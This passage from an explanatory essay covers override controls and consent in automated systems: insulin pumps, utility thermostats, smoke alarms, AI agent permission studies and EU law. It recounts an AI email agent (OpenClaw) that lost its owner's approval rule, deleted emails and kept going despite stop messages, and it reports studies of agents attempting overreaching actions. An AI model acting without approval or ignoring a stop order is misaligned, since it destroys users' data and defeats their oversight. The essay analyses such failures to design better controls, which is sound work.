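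Changes in routine caused a different problem. When one participant moved from inactive work to a more physical job, the algorithm kept dosing for the old routine, and their glucose went low at least three or four times a day. Health staff advised people who asked for help with this problem to turn off automatic mode until the pump had adapted. This stopped the algorithm from overdosing, but it left wearers to make all the dosing decisions during the days when their insulin needs were changing most. People who had grown used to automatic mode found this hard, as one would expect from Bainbridge's argument about fading skills.

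Hjortdahl and colleagues also describe the reverse case. On rest days and sick days, people who trained hard most days needed more insulin than the pump would give. One wanted to be able to tell the pump "I can take the responsibility", and offered to sign a document saying so.

Distrust contributed to many of these decisions. Nefs reports that people trust automated systems least with exercise and meals, and that those who have managed their own diabetes for many years are more sceptical. People who already had good glucose control found it especially hard to let the algorithm take over, while people with poorer control often adapted easily. This may be because they judged the algorithm against their own earlier results. Keeping glucose in range 70 percent of the time is a great improvement for someone who was managing 45 percent, but a step down for someone who was managing 80.

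A wearer who can't openly get more insulin from the pump may enter false information to get it. Nefs describes people who enter carbohydrate they don't plan to eat, and notes that many are reluctant to tell their doctors. If one unit covers 15 grams of carbohydrate for the example wearer, entering 30 grams adds 2 units, enough to lower glucose by 100 mg/dL. The pump also records a meal that wasn't eaten. An algorithm that uses meals in its forecasts will then predict a rise in glucose that doesn't happen, and may cut basal insulin too late.

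A built-in way to request more insulin would be safer. Raising the basal rate by half for an hour would add 0.35 units, enough to lower glucose by about 18 mg/dL, and the pump would have an accurate record of the dose. Only two of the six commercial systems in Kadiyala's 2024 comparison had a mode for temporarily increasing insulin.

There is good reason to refuse some of these requests. A frustrated wearer who sees 220 on the screen may forget the insulin that is still active, which the pump includes in its calculation. Nefs also warns that constant intervention leaves an algorithm too little room to learn. But a wearer whose request is refused may not stay on the algorithm's dose if they can report a meal they haven't eaten or switch the whole system off. A small, limited override is safer than the workarounds people use without one.

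### Three overrides that failed

On a hot afternoon in August 2022, the utility Xcel Energy locked the smart thermostats of about 22,000 customers in Colorado for several hours, some at 78°F or higher. The customers had joined a program that paid them for letting Xcel reduce their air conditioning when demand for electricity was high. They could normally override these adjustments, but this time the company had declared an energy emergency. Whether they understood when they enrolled that this could happen is a question of consent. They had no working override during the emergency, even though the thermostat was within easy reach.

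Xcel had a reason for the lock. If everyone opts out, the program saves no power when the grid is most strained, and a blackout would turn off every air conditioner. But a utility could allow overrides and enrol more homes to make up for them. If one household in ten overrode, it would need about 24,400 homes instead of 22,000 to save the same amount of power. That seems a small increase in exchange for letting a household cool a room for a baby or a person with heart disease, whose needs the utility can't detect.

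The smoke alarm from Nest, maker of the learning thermostat, had the opposite weakness. People could silence the Nest Protect by waving an arm at it, which was useful when the cause was burnt toast. But people in a burning room also wave their arms and run about, so they could silence the alarm by accident. In April 2014, Nest stopped selling the alarm after laboratory tests suggested that other movements nearby could activate the feature. In May, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission announced a recall of about 440,000 units. Nest turned the feature off remotely on alarms connected to the internet.

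Making the alarm easy to silence was a sensible goal, because people who can't quiet a smoke alarm while cooking may take out its battery and leave it out. The mistake was to use a gesture that people also make in an emergency, which could delay a fire warning.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described losing control of a personal agent called OpenClaw. She had asked it to suggest which emails to delete from her inbox and to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was much larger, and by her account the agent lost her instruction when it condensed its conversation history to save space. It started deleting emails and kept going after she sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, so she had to run to its host computer to shut it down.

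Both of her controls failed because they were only text in the conversation. The agent could lose her requirement for approval like any other text, and it had to read, understand and obey her order to stop while it was still working on its task. Tang and colleagues' proposal to keep permissions in a separate record would have protected the approval requirement. Stopping the agent requires a switch that cuts off its access to the account without going through the language model, like the revocable token that Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez gave their home agent.

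### What an override needs

The person has to be able to reach the control when they need it. Yue had her phone with her, but the switch that worked was on another machine. Hjortdahl's participants had the same problem with their pumps, whose screens were under several layers of clothing when they were skiing at 20 degrees below zero. Some got glucose alerts on a phone or watch, but this required a compatible model and some technical skill. The person also has to know there is something to override. Control-IQ can start a bolus silently, so the wearer may not know about it.

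An override also has to be fast, and how fast depends on what the system is doing. If a system takes k actions a minute, each wrong action does harm h, and the person needs s minutes to notice and stop it, the total harm is about

k × s × h

If an agent deletes 60 emails a minute and its owner needs two minutes to stop it, it will delete 120 emails. A stop button on the phone might cut the delay to half a minute and the loss to 30 emails. A designer can also slow the agent down or reduce the harm each deletion does. At five deletions a minute, the owner would lose only 10 emails in two minutes, but the agent would need ten hours to clear 3,000. If the agent instead moves emails to a folder where they stay for 30 days, each mistake does almost no harm and the speed hardly matters, so a recoverable folder is the better choice whenever the action allows it.

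The control has to work even if the system is confused, busy or faulty. An order that the system has to interpret doesn't meet this requirement, and neither does a thermostat dial that someone elsewhere can disable. A manufacturer can test the control by issuing the stop command during the longest and most complicated task the system performs. Yue's trial on a small inbox didn't reveal the problem because it never filled the agent's memory.

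Making an override easy to use also makes it easy to trigger by accident. The right balance depends on which error does more harm.

| Override | If someone triggers it by mistake | If it is too hard to use | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an email agent | The work is late | It deletes or sends more messages | One tap, from any device |
| Silence a smoke alarm | People may get out too late | People remove the battery | A deliberate press that lasts a few minutes and doesn't work in heavy smoke |
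| Suspend insulin | Glucose rises over hours | Glucose may fall dangerously low within the hour | Quick to use, with a time limit and an alert before insulin restarts |
| Ask for more insulin | Glucose may fall too low | Glucose stays high, or the wearer fakes a meal | A confirmation step and a cap on the extra dose |
| Refuse a utility's temperature change | The grid saves slightly less power | The home may become dangerously hot | A turn of the dial |

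The insulin pump needs different controls for different actions. Suspending insulin should take one or two presses, because falling glucose leaves little time, and requesting more should take longer. A single confirmation screen for both would be too slow for suspending insulin or too easy to dismiss when requesting more.

After an override, the person needs to be able to tell what the system is doing, and the system needs an accurate record of what happened. If someone takes off an insulin pump to go running without suspending it, the software counts the insulin that drips out of the tube as delivered. When they reconnect, it may hold back a correction dose because it calculates that this insulin is still active. Suspending the pump keeps the record accurate, but the wearer may forget to restart it. The pump can prevent this by having the wearer set a duration when they suspend it, showing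 when insulin will resume and sounding an alert at that time.

An agent can keep a complete log, so there is less reason for its state to be unclear. After an emergency stop, it should list which emails it deleted, how to restore them, and which emails it had selected but not yet deleted. It should stay stopped until the owner restarts it. An insulin pump should instead resume at least its basal flow without waiting for the wearer, because a night without insulin is dangerous, while sorting email can wait a day.

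## Consent to automatic action

The Colorado households whose thermostats locked in 2022 had agreed to let their utility adjust the air conditioning. They may not have realised that they could be unable to override it on a hot afternoon. Any system that acts without asking relies on an earlier agreement like this one, so it matters what the person agreed to and whether the system still does the same thing.

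### Data, inferences and actions

Collecting data about a person, drawing conclusions from it and acting on those conclusions each need separate permission. A glucose sensor worn without a pump only collects data. Software can infer from the sensor's readings that the wearer eats at 2:00 a.m. or often skips breakfast. An insulin pump that detects unannounced meals has to make such inferences, and most wearers would welcome their use in choosing a dose but might object if the manufacturer passed them to an insurer.

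People can also agree to an action while allowing very little data collection. An automatic hall light needs to detect movement, but it doesn't need to identify the person or record how often they get up at night.

Two permissions that are acceptable separately can be harmful together. An agent that may read its owner's medical letters and may also post in the family chat can tell the whole family about a diagnosis, even though the owner never agreed to that. The risk of letting an agent read something therefore depends on what else the agent can do.

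### One agreement for 105,000 decisions

An insulin pump that revises the dose every five minutes does so about 105,000 times a year, so its wearer can't consent to each dose separately. Instead, the wearer consents to a rule for choosing doses, usually on the day they start using the pump, and this consent means little unless they understand the rule. Most people can weigh "at most one automatic bolus an hour, and never more than 6 units," but not "the algorithm will optimise your insulin."

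The rule may also change after the wearer has agreed to it, because some insulin pumps retune themselves. The 780G, CamAPS FX and Omnipod 5 recalibrate from the total daily insulin, while families and clinicians adjust Control-IQ by hand. *A Comparison of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, by Pemberton, Collins and colleagues at a children's hospital in Birmingham, England, found that children on the self-adjusting pumps spent about 4 percentage points more of the day with their glucose between 70 and 140 mg/dL. The comparison was not randomised, so other differences between the families may explain the gap.

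A family with a self-adjusting pump approves the method once and has less fine control afterwards, whereas a family with Control-IQ can approve each change. To do so, however, the family needs a computer to upload the pump's data and someone to help interpret it. Two-thirds of the children in Birmingham came from the most deprived group, and Pemberton and colleagues warn that manual uploads and adjustments could put such families at a disadvantage.

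Manufacturers can also change the rule by updating the software. The higher basal limit in Control-IQ+ makes no difference to the wearer in the earlier examples, who uses far less basal insulin than the old limit allowed. But if an update lowered the target for automatic boluses from 110 to 100 mg/dL, most of this wearer's boluses would grow by about 0.12 units, enough to lower glucose by another 6 mg/dL. The wearer could reasonably accept or refuse this change, but only if the manufacturer explained its effect on doses and glucose.

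Asking the wearer of an insulin pump to approve every update would cause harm, because some people would leave the question unanswered for months while faults went unrepaired. A manufacturer could tighten a dose limit or repair a defect without asking and tell the wearer afterwards. It would ask before installing any update that allowed the pump to give more insulin than before, and leave the old version running until the wearer replied.

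### Three ways to permit an agent's actions

AI agents make consent harder because their actions vary much more than insulin doses do. Developers have three main ways to get permission for these actions.

| Design | When the person decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Just before it happens | People tire of prompts and stop reading them |
| Let a model review each action | Only when the model passes an action on | The person can't see why the model let the others through |
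| Set standing rules | Before the agent starts | A rule may not suit a case that nobody foresaw |

Some assistants ask the user to approve a whole plan at once. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that watches the user's apps with read-only tools, proposes a task and starts only if the user accepts. It then has access to every app in the test and sends no further message until it finishes or finds the task impossible. The user's approval therefore covers every step, including any the user did not foresee. The researchers tested the assistant on simulated users instructed to reject vague proposals, and real people may be less strict.

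### Standing rules in an experiment

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared the three main designs in an August 2026 study of 113 people who lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of email, an airport trip and the tasks that followed it.

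Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its assigned tasks. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, were attempts to phone the airport, add $12 of travel insurance, buy a $25 lounge pass, permanently delete an old timesheet, read bank transactions, read private messages, and announce publicly that the user was travelling.

Participants in one group decided whether to allow or deny each action. For the second group, a language model had reviewed the actions in advance, letting eight run and passing ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. Participants in the third group first chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and seeing private information. Five actions, all necessary for the tasks, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

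| | Approve each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreaching actions approved when a prompt appeared | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Time spent on rules and prompts | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action did (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than model review did (3.2 to 25.8), but this difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People completed nearly all the necessary actions under every design. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts by about 40 percent, but the 13-second saving in total time could easily be due to chance.

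The rules did badly mostly because they left the decision until later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, 199 of the 245 overreaching actions in this group led to a prompt, and people approved 133 of those. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so people had approved by hand 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

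When a rule settled the matter, it blocked 31 of 46 overreaching actions (67 percent), slightly better than approving each action. Those rules came from people who were willing to commit themselves, so forcing everyone to choose "allow" or "never" might not work as well. But more people could have chosen "never" for private information without blocking any acceptable action, because both actions in that category were overreach. Of the 35 people, 23 chose "ask" instead. If all 35 had chosen "never," the group would have blocked 54 percent of overreach instead of 40 percent.

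The experiment doesn't show why people who had set rules approved more at the prompts. Part of the difference arose because people who had chosen "never" for a category, and would probably have refused, got no prompts for it. That can't account for the lower overall blocking rate, which includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. If the participants with rules had approved as rarely as those who saw every action, their group's blocking rate would have been about 61 percent. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan did not test this.

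People may want an action that counts as overreach. Among people who approved each action, 88 percent let the assistant phone the airport, and many travellers would want the insurance. But the gap in approvals remains even excluding the phone call, at 61 percent for people with standing rules and 32 percent for people who approved each action. Outcomes under standing rules matched people's previously stated preferences about as often as outcomes under model review did.

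The session lasted about 11 minutes, with invented accounts and no money at stake. Participants had no chance to regret an approval and tighten a rule the next day, which is how people might learn to use standing rules well. Yan also added participants to the standing-rules group after random assignment ended. The gap was larger, at 25 points, among the 94 people from the randomised phase, but only 16 of them had set rules.

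A product that offers standing rules also has to match each action to the right rule. Yan fixed the matches in advance for the experiment. In a separate test, a language model sorted tools by their names and descriptions, and a simulated "never" rule failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have stopped. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered this to 11 percent. A bank transfer that the software mistakes for a calendar entry would run despite a "never" rule on transfers, so spending also needs a limit in the payment system.

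People might be more willing to agree to automatic action if the rules were narrower. Someone who won't let an agent message just anyone may be happy for it to message their sister. Yan suggests that an agent could propose such a rule after repeated approvals and ask the user to confirm it. For reversible actions, it could instead show a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

Assistants can also learn how much independence a person wants. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant trained on simulated users and then adapted to individuals from simple feedback. In a study with 34 people, participants reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted. This kind of learning can help an assistant choose when to ask, but a person who has welcomed its suggestions has not agreed to let it act. The user should still confirm a rule,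 such as the paper's example "always ask before purchases over $50," before the assistant relies on it.

### Asking only about risky messages

In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied an agent's access to data separately from its freedom to act. They asked 450 people in the United States for real personal details, including some they wanted to keep from colleagues or relatives. An agent then represented each person in a simulated group chat about either work or a family trip.

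The agent could read all the details, only the non-sensitive ones, or none. It either needed approval for every message, sent every message itself, or sent messages itself unless a detector flagged possible sensitive information. Each of the nine combinations had 50 people.

People whose agent could read everything were the most worried about privacy and trusted the agent least. Restricting the agent to non-sensitive details lowered concern by 1.39 points on the survey scale and raised trust by 0.88. Changing when the agent asked for approval had a smaller effect. Compared with approving every message, approving only flagged messages lowered concern by 0.79 points and raised trust by 0.49. Letting the agent act without approval did not significantly change either.

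Approving fewer messages also made people feel more in control, and it may have helped them spot leaks. Of those who approved only flagged messages, 68 percent correctly judged whether the agent had revealed something private, compared with 62 percent of those who approved every message and 58 percent of those who approved none. But each group had at most 150 people, so chance could easily produce a gap of six points.

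When the agent could read everything, 37 percent of people did not notice that it had shared something they had marked as sensitive. The detector also missed about one in six messages that contained sensitive information. Limiting what the agent can read avoids both problems, because it can't reveal a fact it has never received. But the agent also can't use that fact to help. For example, a travel-booking agent that doesn't know about a heart condition may book a hotel at the top of a steep hill.

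These were short simulations, and people might worry more about an agent that writes to their actual family. Even so, the feeling of control seems a poor guide to how well people are protected. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people felt more in control when they had fewer decisions to make. In Yan's, the feeling of control was equally high under all three designs, although the designs blocked different amounts of overreach.

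### What Dots and Muse ask permission for

OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, two personal agents that went on sale in September 2026, combine these designs. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, published on December 2, describes a Dot that notices a price cut on a television its owner bought weeks earlier. It checks the shop's policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. The Dot could notice the price cut only because the owner had already given it permission to track their purchases.

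US subscribers approve purchases through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). For each purchase, the owner checks the item, the total and the card, then confirms with their face or fingerprint (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款*). Neither the shop nor the Dot receives the real card number. Dots can also sign in to websites with stored passwords (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*).

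OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four settings for apps that people connect to ChatGPT. Under the strictest, ChatGPT asks before it reads or changes anything. Without asking, it can only read under the second setting, take "low-risk" actions under the third, and take any supported action under the loosest, which is available only for some apps and accounts. Actions that may need more review include sending a message, deleting a file, making a purchase and sharing health information. The page covers connected apps in general and does not mention Dots.

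Some of these prompts also offer an "Always allow" button, which turns one approval into a standing rule. People are badly placed to set a rule at that moment, because they want to finish the current task and have only one example to go on. OpenAI limits this risk by omitting the button for actions that need extra safety review. Tightening a setting later doesn't disconnect the app, so someone who wants to end its access has to disconnect it separately.

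Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) promises that Muse will check with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or buying something. Users choose which apps Muse can access and whether it can send email or only read it. They can also see what it has done and what it plans to do. A separate agent called Sentinel reviews whatever Muse tries to do on the internet and allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user (Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026)).

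Muse has weaker consent rules for data than for purchases. The agent needs a user's approval before it buys a birthday card, but Meta may use the user's conversations as training data unless the user opts out.

Both companies rely on prompts for the most sensitive actions, but Yan's participants often approved purchases that nobody had asked for. A spending limit would protect someone who approves prompts without reading them.

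### Children, people with dementia and visitors

A parent agrees to an insulin pump on behalf of a five-year-old, but a fifteen-year-old can understand most of what the pump does. In English law, since the Gillick case in 1985, a child under 16 has been able to consent to treatment if they understand it well enough. A family could follow the same principle with a pump's settings. A nine-year-old can decide whether alerts vibrate or sound in class, years before choosing a glucose target. A teenager may accept automatic dosing but object to a parent following every reading on a phone, so the family should settle the two questions separately.

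Dots are available only to adults on personal Plus and Pro plans, but an adult's inbox can still contain information about children, such as school reports and messages about doctors' appointments.

Dementia usually causes a gradual and uneven loss of the ability to make decisions. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, capacity is assessed for a particular decision at a particular time. A woman with dementia may be able to consent to a light that comes on when she gets up but not to a system that infers confusion from her movements and reports it to her son. She can make some of these choices in advance, while she still understands them, and name someone to decide the rest.

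If the son decides for her, he may gain from the monitoring himself, because it lets him worry less or visit less often. The Act requires him to decide in her best interests and to consider her past and present wishes and less restrictive options. If she keeps unplugging the sensor, that is evidence of her wishes, even if she can't explain why. A system that messaged the son to plug it back in each time would treat her objection as a technical fault.

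A rule that works well for other people can also fail for people with dementia. The home monitor in the earlier example called for help if nobody answered its question, because it assumed that 95 percent of people who were fine would reply. If only 60 percent of people with dementia who were fine replied, 380 of the 950 false signals would go unanswered, as would 35 of the 50 real emergencies. The probability of an emergency after silence would then be about 8 percent, just under the 9 percent that justified a call, so the monitor should alert a nearby relative or carer first.

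Visitors rarely have a real choice about being monitored, even when they are told about it. A guest who learns at the door that the house has cameras can only accept them or go home, and a paid carer who objects may lose the job. The household can do more than give notice by switching off sensors in the room where a guest sleeps and by not letting the system draw conclusions about people who don't live in the house.

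Personal agents extend this problem beyond the home. In Meta's own example, Muse remembers the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before it sends dinner invitations. This is considerate, but the friends disclosed their allergies or religious rules to their host, not to a company's software. The user can give permission for their own accounts, but can't really consent for everyone who has written to them.

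### European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be specific, informed and freely given, and as easy to withdraw as to give. If a company relies on consent to use health data, that consent must be explicit. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activity, so it mostly does not govern what relatives do with their own sensors, but the company that processes the data is not exempt. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that filmed the street.

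Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Decisions that use health data generally need explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

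The Court of Justice interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR broadly in a December 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Data protection authorities similarly warn in their guidance that a company can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human check.

Nobody has settled whether an insulin dose falls under Article 22. One cycle of basal insulin lowers the example wearer's glucose by about 3 mg/dL, which is hardly significant, but a mistaken bolus could put the same person in hospital. If the article applies, its safeguards suit insulin dosing poorly. Someone refused a loan can ask an employee to reconsider, but a bolus finishes working before anyone could review it. For a pump wearer, the useful equivalents are an override within reach and a clear record of each dose. Under a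 recital to the regulation, decisions covered by the article should not concern children, although the authorities' guidance accepts exceptions, such as to protect a child's welfare.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight rather than consent, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and bring it "to a halt in a safe state." For an insulin pump, that state is usually the preset basal rate.

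Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale, as automated insulin pumps do. Some pump algorithms may fall outside the Act because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Organisations that use high-risk systems have duties under the Act, such as assigning competent staff to oversee them, but people who use one privately do not. A hospital must therefore train someone to supervise its system, while the maker of a home device has to allow for the possibility that the person supervising it is asleep.

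The Act, adopted in 2024, originally applied these requirements to medical devices from August 2, 2027. Amendments that EU negotiators agreed on in May 2026 move that date to August 2, 2028. They also move the date for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

A thermostat or a general personal agent is not on that list, so Article 14 doesn't normally apply to it. The article doesn't require a stop control for an agent that deletes its owner's email, even though the owner may need one as urgently as a pump wearer does.
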